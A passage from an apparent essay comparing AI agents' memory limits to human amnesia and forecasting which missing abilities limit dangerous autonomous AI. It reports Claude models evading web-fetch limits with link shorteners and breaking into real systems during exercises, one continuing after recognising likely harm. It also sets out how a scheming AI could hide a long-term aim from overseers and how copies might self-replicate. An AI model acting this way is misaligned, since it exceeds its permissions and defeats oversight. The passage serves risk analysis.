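- They used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool that fetched web pages for them.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

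These cases differ from goal neglect, even though a restriction is a kind of requirement. People who neglect a rule behave as if it did not exist, as Duncan's volunteers did. An agent that sends a link through a shortening service is responding to the restriction, because it would otherwise have no reason to use the service.

The workarounds therefore look like a different failure, in which the agent treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task and may never have recognized it as a rule. When a tool fails to open a page, the agent can't tell from that alone whether someone has forbidden the page or the tool is limited, and much useful work involves getting around a tool's limits. The sensitive form is harder to classify, because the agent may have overlooked a reason not to send it, or seen the reason and sent it anyway.

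More serious incidents suggest the same pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concludes that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given", though in some cases they tried to stop the task.

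A mistaken belief that the systems were simulated, and that attacking them would therefore harm nobody, does not seem to fully explain these break-ins. Anthropic tested this explanation by editing one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and still continued the attack. This is closer to knowing without doing than anything else in the reports, but the model failed to restrain itself while pursuing the goal of the exercise throughout.

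This also differs from what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acts against a user's instructions because of a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. In the security exercises, the models were doing their assigned task, but with methods that nobody should have allowed.

Shallice and Burgess's patients are a partial parallel, because they too stayed with one task and neglected other requirements. But they gained nothing by it, whereas each of Claude's workarounds brought it closer to finishing. Researchers could use this difference to distinguish neglecting rules from pursuing a task too hard. An agent that neglects rules should break them about as often whether or not they obstruct its task, and more often when the instructions are long and complicated. An agent that pursues its task too hard should mainly break the rules that obstruct it.

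## In what sense do AI agents have amnesia?

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to people with amnesia, who keep what they learned before their injury and can use what is in front of them now, but cannot turn it into lasting memories. A language model likewise has what it learned in training and what is in the current session, but it keeps nothing from the session once it ends. The comparison describes the gap between sessions well, but it mostly fails within a session.

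### Weights, context and files

*AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three places where a model's information can be held. The weights are the numbers inside the network, which developers set during training. The context window is the text the model can use at one time, including the record of an agent's own actions. Outside stores are files and databases that the scaffold can search and copy into the context.

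| Where the information is | Closest human counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What a patient learned before the injury | Patients go on acquiring some skills and habits, but a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed |
| Context window | Working memory | The window can hold a book or more |
| Notes and files | A diary | A model can read a long file in seconds |

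H.M. could fill in crosswords about the world before 1953 but not after it, and a model's knowledge also stops at a certain date. But the model's amnesia is more complete than his in one respect. H.M. could still learn some things through long practice, while a model with fixed weights doesn't improve at a job even after doing it ten thousand times.

A context window can hold far more than human working memory, with the largest holding millions of tokens. H.M. made 215 runs through the 28-choice maze without improving. A record of that many runs would list 6,020 correct choices, which would take up very little of such a window even with the wrong turns added. Lack of room would therefore not explain a model's failure to learn the maze within one session.

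A model might still fail to use information in its context window. Liang and colleagues report that models attend more to the beginning and end of the window and are more likely to overlook the middle. Long contexts also take a lot of computation to process. Storing information outside the window avoids both problems, but the scaffold then has to find the right passage, and an irrelevant one can mislead the model.

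### The zero for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known diagnosis of amnesia in AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It measures progress towards AGI by scoring AI out of ten on each of ten abilities, which come from a theory that psychologists built on a century of mental testing.

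| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A model scores points for storing memories by doing things like naming someone it met yesterday, recalling a shopping list, or formatting a balance sheet by a rule it was given earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues did not allow outside tools on these tests, so a score of zero is almost inevitable for a model with fixed weights and no notes, because it has nowhere to store yesterday's conversation. A far more capable model of the same design would also score zero.

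Other scores are out of date. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback. The suggested test of this ability is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which H.M. passed. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, whose games also have unstated rules, suggests that the best models no longer have this gap. The total of 57%, from 2025, is therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

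### Does a workaround count as memory?

Hendrycks and colleagues knew that products built on GPT-5 could look things up. They call long contexts and document retrieval "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They consider a long context an inefficient substitute for memory, and one that fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated information. Retrieval can fetch a fact from a database, but they do not think it replaces a memory that takes in private experience as it happens. They warn that a model could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired if it scored zero for storing memories.

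Critics reply that if a system does the job, its method doesn't make it incapable. They also doubt that anyone can say which methods are workarounds. GPT-5 could write out its reasoning before answering some of the questions, and nobody deducted points for that, even though it uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic. Cost does not separate real abilities from workarounds either, because training a model is itself very expensive. A system of several parts might do everything a person can, even if each part would fail the tests alone.

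The critics seem right about what a system can do. J.C. lived independently with his diaries and alarms, and it would be odd to say that he only appeared to. But he still had amnesia, and anyone who wanted to understand his difficulties needed to know that. A test of what an agent can accomplish should leave its notes in place. The notes should be removed to find out what the model lacks, which is all the zero measures.

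Hendrycks and colleagues' better argument is the practical one that the workarounds will fail if the work goes on long enough. Whether they fail depends on how good the notes are.

### How agents keep notes

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how agents usually preserve information. When an agent finishes a task, it writes short memories and detailed documentation for its successors. The memories (for example, that a company prefers to communicate in German) are included in the context of every later session, while the documentation stays on disk until an agent needs it. If the context fills up in the middle of a task, the agent writes a summary and continues from that, which is called compaction.

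For coding agents, *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026) recommends combining a hand-edited file that people review every quarter, automatic memories that expire after 90 days, and special instructions for compaction. The instructions matter because the standard compaction summary is meant to be brief and may drop what the agent has learned about how the software fits together.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* roughly calculates how long such memories could accumulate before they run out of space. Suppose a model has a million-token context window and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it will fill the other half in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, the space will last 500 days, and by then a newer model could have taken over and condensed the notes. The essay concludes that notes could replace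 changes to the weights for most practical purposes.

The agent depends on good notes, which are hard to write. It has to work out which of the things it knows came from the current session, and what a fresh copy of the model would do with them. The model that reads the notes can also misuse them. According to the essay, Kimi K2.5 tends to bring up its notes in conversations where they are irrelevant.

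An agent that keeps rewriting its notes also risks making them worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that a model writes in one go, from a complete record of its work, with notes that it revises batch by batch, which is closer to what a working agent has to do. Useful notes became faulty as the model kept revising them. J.C. also had to keep revising his system, but his revisions improved it.

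Even so, notes can help a lot. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), researchers developed a set of notes with one mid-sized model and gave the notes unchanged to other models. Claude Opus 5 improved by 15.6 points on a set of simulated retail tasks. On airline tasks, where it already scored about 90, it improved by one point. But a high starting score does not explain every small gain. Two tests began at almost the same score, 72.4 and 73.5, yet the same notes added 15.6 points in one and 4.8 in the other.

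Some companies now have agents review their notes between sessions. PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs* reports that both companies introduced such a feature, and that OpenAI's raised ChatGPT's success at recalling memories from 41.5% to 82.8%. But an agent can remember more about a user without getting better at a job.

### Moving memories into the weights

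Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, and some forecasts of AI progress depend on it. The obvious approach would be to keep training the model. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) describe in *Introducing Nested Learning* as losing proficiency at old tasks while learning new ones. The loss occurs because new training alters weights that the old tasks rely on.

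In Google's sleep framework, Behrouz and colleagues try to prevent this by giving new memories their own weights. They took the idea from an account of human memory in which the hippocampus quickly stores the day's events and passes them during deep sleep to the cortex, which learns more slowly and keeps the general lessons.

Their model contains a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000. Before the faster block overwrites what it has learned, the model stops taking in new information and goes through three steps:

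1. It calculates the faster block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of extra weights to the slower block. It then trains only these, until the changed model responds much as the old one did.
3. It applies the new weights to the faster block and clears out any extra weights that earlier sleeps had added there.

The slower block's existing weights stay frozen throughout, which should protect what it already holds. In the example, the faster block would pass on its contents ten times before the slower one updated.

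In a second phase, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material. It mixes in some unrelated knowledge at random, picks the most promising pieces, and trains a separate copy of itself on each. The model earns a reward for a piece if the copy trained on it does better on a test, so over time it learns to write material that helps.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the first phase on small Llama models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights. In one experiment, the models sorted texts into a growing set of categories. Those that slept were the most accurate on all three collections of text, ahead of models that relied on their context. They also answered questions about long documents better, and improved further with more stages of consolidation.

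Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, presents this as a way for models to keep absorbing facts and reason better. The results are encouraging, but sorting texts is very different from running a project for a month. Dreaming also needs a test of whether a copy has improved, which is hard to provide for work such as Epoch AI's charts.

*UniMem* (2026) describes a system that combines weights and notes. The system moves recurring tasks into separate blocks of weights and leaves rare ones in a store that the model searches. On a stream of 100 tasks, a small Llama model with this system gave exactly the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 41% for a method that compresses each task into a single token. People who gave back their NeuroPage pagers may have ended up with a similar division between habits and reminders.

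### Measuring what experience adds

An agent may do well on the tenth task in a series because it learned from the first nine, or because it was good at such tasks all along. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice, once with its experience of the earlier tasks and once starting afresh every time. They express the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

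gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark has six series, in areas including software, sales forecasting and poker. The tasks in each series share a hidden pattern that the model could not have learned in training. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for making fewer, so it benefits from remembering what the names mean. Halfway through, the tables' names and formats change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

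These are some of the average results across the six series:

| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compacts its history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Automatic retrieval of memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
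| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| A playbook updated after each task (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| The model's own notes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems. It did work better than notes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and notes did slightly better than the full history with Gemini, though the margins of error overlap.

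The full history also has an advantage because each series has only tens of tasks, so a large window can hold most of what happened. An agent that worked for a year would have to leave things out, so the quality of its notes would matter more. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments last longer. They did not test any method that changes the weights, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used.

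The gains behind these averages differed widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65% on sales forecasting, but in the series on disease studies, the best system overall learned almost nothing, apparently because coincidences in the data misled it.

Some of the failures look more like frontal lobe damage than amnesia. In the database series, agents often formed a wrong belief early on and stuck to it, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In card sorting, the frontal patient K.M. similarly stuck to old rules, whereas H.M. quickly forgot them. A better memory could make such an agent perform worse.

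A low gain can also mean that the earlier tasks contained nothing worth remembering. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling how the tasks relate to one another. In some of its task streams, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones, while in others, as in most existing benchmarks, there is no guarantee that anything can be reused. The paper measures how much each memory system gained from earlier tasks in coding, research and language reasoning.

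Good and bad memory systems performed almost alike on the ordinary streams, but the controlled streams showed clearer differences in how well they learned. On the ordinary streams and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes did harm. *PATH-Bench* (2026) takes the idea of controlled streams further. It first measures how much experience of each task helps or hurts performance on another, then builds some series of tasks in which the history mostly helps and others in which it mostly hurts.

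*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a survey from October 2026, reports similar results across the wider field. Special memory methods help only in some cases, and ordinary context can match or beat them. Raw records of past work can make an agent worse at new tasks, while general lessons drawn from those records do not. The harm occurs mostly on tasks that the agent could not have solved without memory.

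### Is explicit memory the missing piece?

Park (2026) argues in *Position* that better notes will not be enough for human-level AI, because language models lack explicit memory. Explicit memory, which amnesia impairs, holds facts and events, while implicit memory holds habits and skills.

Park thinks training a language model resembles forming a habit. Errors change the weights a little at a time over a vast number of examples. The hippocampus, by contrast, can store an event after a single exposure. It uses a small set of neurons, which keeps memories of similar events distinct, and it can later reconstruct the whole memory from a fragment. Park wants engineers to build a module that works this way, and expects it to help with long-term planning, logical reasoning, and knowing what one does and doesn't know.

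The evidence from patients supports only part of this. H.M. did well on several reasoning tests despite his amnesia. Park could answer that H.M. kept the facts and concepts he had learned before his operation, and that reasoning relies on those. The argument then depends on whether a model's weights contain anything equivalent. Park says they do not, while supporters of a rival theory compare the weights to the store of general knowledge in the human cortex.

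Park also writes that solving high-level logical problems by statistical habit alone would be nearly impossible. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are hard to reconcile with this, unless the model has more than habits. Park explains earlier successes by saying that models are trained on far more text than any person reads, and train more efficiently than a brain can, but this could explain almost any later success too. Park recognises this problem and proposes a stricter test, which is to train a model without any multiplication exercises, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply.

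The case for a new kind of memory is stronger for work that outlasts the context window, such as a year-long project. A person with amnesia would also find such a project very hard. A file of notes already meets one of Park's requirements, since it can store an event after a single exposure, but it is worse at retrieving the event from a vague cue.

Park also rules out memory updates that depend mainly on correcting errors, which is how Google's sleep framework trains its extra weights. If a model using this framework could reliably recall a single conversation weeks later without notes, Park would be wrong about how such a memory has to work.

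## Which missing ability would hold back dangerous autonomous AI?

Some forecasters think AI agents will stay limited until they can learn from experience, while others expect them to manage without that ability. They disagree partly about how abilities combine. A component is limiting if its absence prevents an outcome however strong the other components are. It is replaceable if other strengths can make up for it, as when J.C. used diaries, alarms and good reasoning to live independently despite his amnesia.

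### Two ways to average ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 on ten abilities, each from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The zero was for storing long-term memories.

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 57%. It treats every ability as replaceable, because an extra 0.1 on one ability makes up for a missing 0.1 on another. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so this mean treats every ability as limiting.

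Suppose a new model scores 0.1 for storing memories and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean is 58%, only one point higher than GPT-5's. The product of its scores is about 0.00073, and the tenth root of that is about 0.49, so the geometric mean rises from 0 to 49%. Perfect memory would raise it only to 61%. By this measure, even a crude memory provides most of the benefit of a perfect one, and improving other abilities doesn't raise the score until a model can store some memories.

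Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats the two averages as settings of a single formula, the generalised mean:

*M* = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here the *x*s are the scores, *n* is how many there are, and *p* sets how much strong abilities can make up for weak ones. The lower *p* is, the more a weak score reduces the result.

| Value of *p* | Name | GPT-5 | Same scores, but 0.1 for storing memories |
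|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% |
| 0.5 | – | 49% | 54% |
| Approaching 0 | Geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% |

Fourati averages the results over a range of *p* values that includes all three named means, which gives GPT-5 a score of about 24%. Fourati reasons that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, so great strength in one area should not hide failure in another.

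Taking the geometric mean of ability scores is a reasonable way to define general intelligence but a poor way to forecast danger. An agent that scored zero for hearing would have a geometric mean of zero and could still break into a computer network. Which components are limiting depends on the job and on what the agent is allowed to use. The zero for memory comes from tests that ruled out notes, but anyone planning to do harm with an agent would let it keep them.

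### Does an agent have to learn on the job?

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who works on AI alignment, compares today's agents to a knowledgeable worker who cannot form new memories. Such a person could do simple office tasks from written instructions. But almost every job has common errors and odd cases that an ordinary worker soon learns to spot. A manager can warn a new data-entry clerk once about two fields that people often swap, but for the worker with amnesia, the manager has to add that warning and every later one to the instructions.

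Herd expects better memory to make agents much easier to teach, save them from solving the same problem twice, and help them track the parts of a large project. He thinks the value of memory is a matter of degree, since agents are already useful without it and even limited memory systems would help.

The patients' cases largely support him. H.M. could do simple assembly work, but the student with hippocampal damage had to give up his PhD. Unlike an AI agent, though, neither could read back a complete record of the past week's work in seconds.

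The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on memory. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, in 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that.

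Patel thinks this overlooks people's ability to learn as they work, which is what makes them valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job contains hundreds of such small judgements, which change from day to day. Building a training programme for each one would cost more than it saved. He expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought that reaching a human level might take another five to ten years.

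Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seems, according to Transformer. Sholto Douglas, a researcher, predicted that the problem would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the answer without overwriting older memories. Google's sleep framework mainly addresses the last requirement, and its published tests used small models, so Douglas's prediction looks premature.

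But in 2026, agents also went from struggling with unfamiliar games to near-perfect scores without continual learning, which counts somewhat against the view that everything depends on it. This progress fits better with the views of the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects ordinary scaling to produce something that looks just like human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that models could transform society even if they never learned continually. Patel could fairly reply that doing well at games doesn't show that an agent can do a job.

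In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort GPT-5's gaps by the size of the advance needed to close them: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer, the network design that language models use. They expect long-term memory storage to need a standard breakthrough and ordinary engineering to be enough for the other gaps, including vision, hearing and speed. They think none of the gaps needs a paradigm shift.

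Khoja, who also worked on the paper with the ten scores, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a total above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Poor memory would keep a model below that threshold even if the total is an arithmetic mean. A model with perfect scores for the other nine abilities and zero for memory would reach only 90%, so it would need to score more than 50% on memory to pass 95%.

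### A forecast from the speed of research

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

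Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

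They then extend several trends into the future, including the quality of AI's research judgement, the share of research tasks that AI does, and how much faster staff say it makes them. Most of the simple methods point to 2027, and one points to mid-2028. None of the methods includes lasting memory as a separate requirement. The assumption is that if the lack of it matters, it will show up as slower progress, and so far progress has sped up.

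This avoids guessing which component matters, but a trend can continue smoothly until it reaches a requirement that has not yet been tested. Outsiders will also find the evidence hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

### METR's time horizon

The AI Futures Project used to base its forecasts on another METR measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take skilled people. METR pays professionals to complete software tasks, gives the same tasks to an agent, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In a simple form, the curve is:

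chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. It may finish any of them in minutes, because the horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can keep going.

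GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do almost all of the test tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

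The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The same proportional increase in task length is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

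Herd suspects that METR's tasks happen to need little memory. If so, the trend would be weak evidence about work that needs a lot. METR's description of its tasks supports his suspicion as far as memories formed before the task are concerned. METR designs tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to both agents and the people it hires, whom it compares to new employees or freelancers. An employee who already knew the project would often be faster.

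Memory matters a lot within a task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. H.M. would have lost track within minutes, but an agent has the record in its context window. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can use its record of the current job, but hardly any evidence that it would do the tenth job better after doing the first nine. Asawa and colleagues measured this improvement across jobs, and their best system achieved only a quarter of the possible gain.

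If real work depends on what people remember about a project, agents should do much worse at real work than METR's tasks suggest, and apparently they do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons, inferred from models' benchmark scores, with the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside AI companies. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

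But memory may not be the reason. Real work is also vaguer, involves other people and is harder to grade, and METR has found that agents generally do worse on messier tasks. Its November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that models were still weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

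### Four dangers

"Dangerous autonomous AI" covers very different things, and an ability that is essential for one may be unnecessary for another.

| Danger | Abilities it seems to need most | Memory it needs from earlier sessions | Support for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network break-in lasting hours | Problem solving, and keeping to a goal through many failed attempts | None | Mostly evidence |
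| Self-replication sustained for months | Earning money, dealing with changes, and keeping to a goal across copies | Records, though perhaps not new skills | Argument |
| A concealed long-term scheme | Planning, deception, and acting at the right moment without a reminder | Depends on the scheme | Argument |
| Automated AI research | Judging which ideas and results matter | Disputed | Some evidence, and argument |

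#### A break-in lasting hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the first danger directly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and specialists had reviewed its security design. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

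Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took five hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions were favourable because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Even so, this is strong evidence that an agent can do serious damage in an afternoon without lasting learning. An attacker new to a network has no earlier visits to remember. The agent needs general knowledge of computer security, which training supplies, and a record of what it has found so far, which a context window or a file can hold. GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not held back by a lack of memory of previous sessions.

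The test is weaker evidence about how an agent would perform on a defended network. Defenders who notice an intruder change passwords and close off routes, so the agent would have to notice that its record was out of date. In the database tasks that Asawa and colleagues set, agents often stuck with an early mistake despite feedback. Alert defenders might therefore expose a weakness that the simulation could not, though it would lie in revising beliefs rather than storing them.

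#### Self-replication for months

An agent that wanted to keep copies of itself running would have to find computers, pay for them or break into them, and replace the ones it lost. It is debatable how much learning this requires. Computer worms have spread for years without learning anything, but they are tiny programs that run on almost any machine. A leading language model needs expensive hardware, and someone will notice if its use isn't paid for.

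Over months, each copy would need to know which accounts still worked and which customers it owed work to. It could keep this in notes, but agents tend to spoil their notes by rewriting them, and a copy that takes over another's record can inherit that copy's drift from the goal.

Making many copies of the AI could make up for some of this unreliability. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of copies fail each month and each survivor makes two new ones. Of 100 copies, 40 survive and make 80 more, for a total of 120. The population would grow by 20% a month without good memory, even though any single copy is likely to fail.

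The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a security update that stops one may stop them all. To recover, the agent would need something more like learning, unless it could work out a new approach from scratch. AISI's result makes that last possibility more plausible than it was a year ago.

#### A concealed long-term scheme

Amnesia looks like a serious handicap for a scheming AI, which has to remember what it has told people and how far its plan has progressed. It could keep notes, but the people who run it could read them. It could disguise the notes, but the copy running in the next session would have to recognise them without anyone else doing so.

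Some schemes need no such record. If training had given a model a hidden aim, every new session would begin with that aim, as H.M. kept what he had learned before his operation. Each session could check whether an opportunity had arrived and behave well if it had not. Nothing would pass between sessions, so there would be no notes to find. A plan that worked in stages, such as slowly winning a manager's trust, would be much harder to carry out this way.

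An autonomous AI might also struggle to act at the right time. Volle's patients were late when they had only the clock to go by. An agent that runs only when someone gives it a task depends even more on outside prompts, unless its scaffold lets it set its own alarms.

All of this is argument rather than evidence. The security exercises in which Claude models broke into real systems don't support it, because those models were openly pursuing the task they had been given. If the argument is right, continual learning would worsen this danger mainly by moving memories out of readable files and into weights, which people mostly can't read.

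#### Automated AI research

People have tried for most of a century to build AI that learns as humans do. Patel doubts that an automated researcher could solve this problem while itself lacking human-like learning and other abilities that children have.

A commenter on his essay argues that continual learning is replaceable. If it is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, agents that speed up ordinary research could cut most of that to one to three years. And although a single agent cannot learn a new skill on the job, thousands of agents could notice that they lack it, build training exercises and update the model. They might need a thousand times as much practice as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could share the work. The commenter admits an exception for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to practice in a thousand different wars.

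Research also suits workers with poor memories better than most jobs do. Scientists already write down their methods and results for people who were not there, and an AI company keeps its code and experiment logs on its servers.

Agents seem to lack judgement. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) considered the model a substantial improvement on tasks with a checkable answer but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research. Epoch AI's tests on its own office work suggest a similar weakness. But human researchers develop their judgement over years of seeing which ideas work, so agents' poor judgement may be a symptom of a lack of lasting learning. No published test separates the two problems.

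AI could double the pace of research while still missing a component of agency, as long as people supply that component. Suppose AI does 60% of a team's work ten times faster and cannot help with the other 40%. A project that took 100 days now takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, so the team works about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, 40 days of human work would remain, which caps the speed-up at 2.5 times.

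This also shows how METR's estimate and Naam's figures could both be right. Agents might double a company's pace by doing many short jobs under human direction. The forecast for 2027 then depends on whether the remaining human share keeps shrinking. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. But such a bottleneck would be hard to see in advance, because a 40% human share that nobody can reduce looks the same today as one that will be gone in a year.

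Automated research matters more than the other dangers here because it could remove whatever limits them. If it produced agents that learn continually, the lack of that ability would no longer limit self-replication or long schemes, and this change could happen quickly. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, raises the further problem that if a model keeps learning after its release, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid.

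## How can an evaluation measure one ability at a time?

Neuropsychologists can start with an ability described by a theory, such as switching between rules, and find a task that requires it. Or they can start with something people need to do, such as shopping, and build a test that resembles it. Two of Shallice and Burgess's patients showed the risk of relying on the first kind of test. They did well on tests of specific abilities but could not get through a list of errands.

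Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006) argue in *The case for the development and use of “ecologically valid” measures* that clinicians inherited many of their standard tests almost by accident. Card sorting and the Stroop test came from theories that psychologists have since moved away from, and survived partly because researchers were concentrating on experiments about theoretical abilities. Burgess and colleagues suggest designing tests around activities instead, as the Multiple Errands and Six Elements tests do, because a clinician can then see more easily what a score means for daily life.

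Activity-based tests, by contrast, can detect a problem without identifying its cause. People fail the Hotel task for many reasons, so a low score doesn't show which ability is impaired. People who evaluate AI agents face the same trade-off, since an ability-based test may miss a danger that an activity-based test might find but not explain.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

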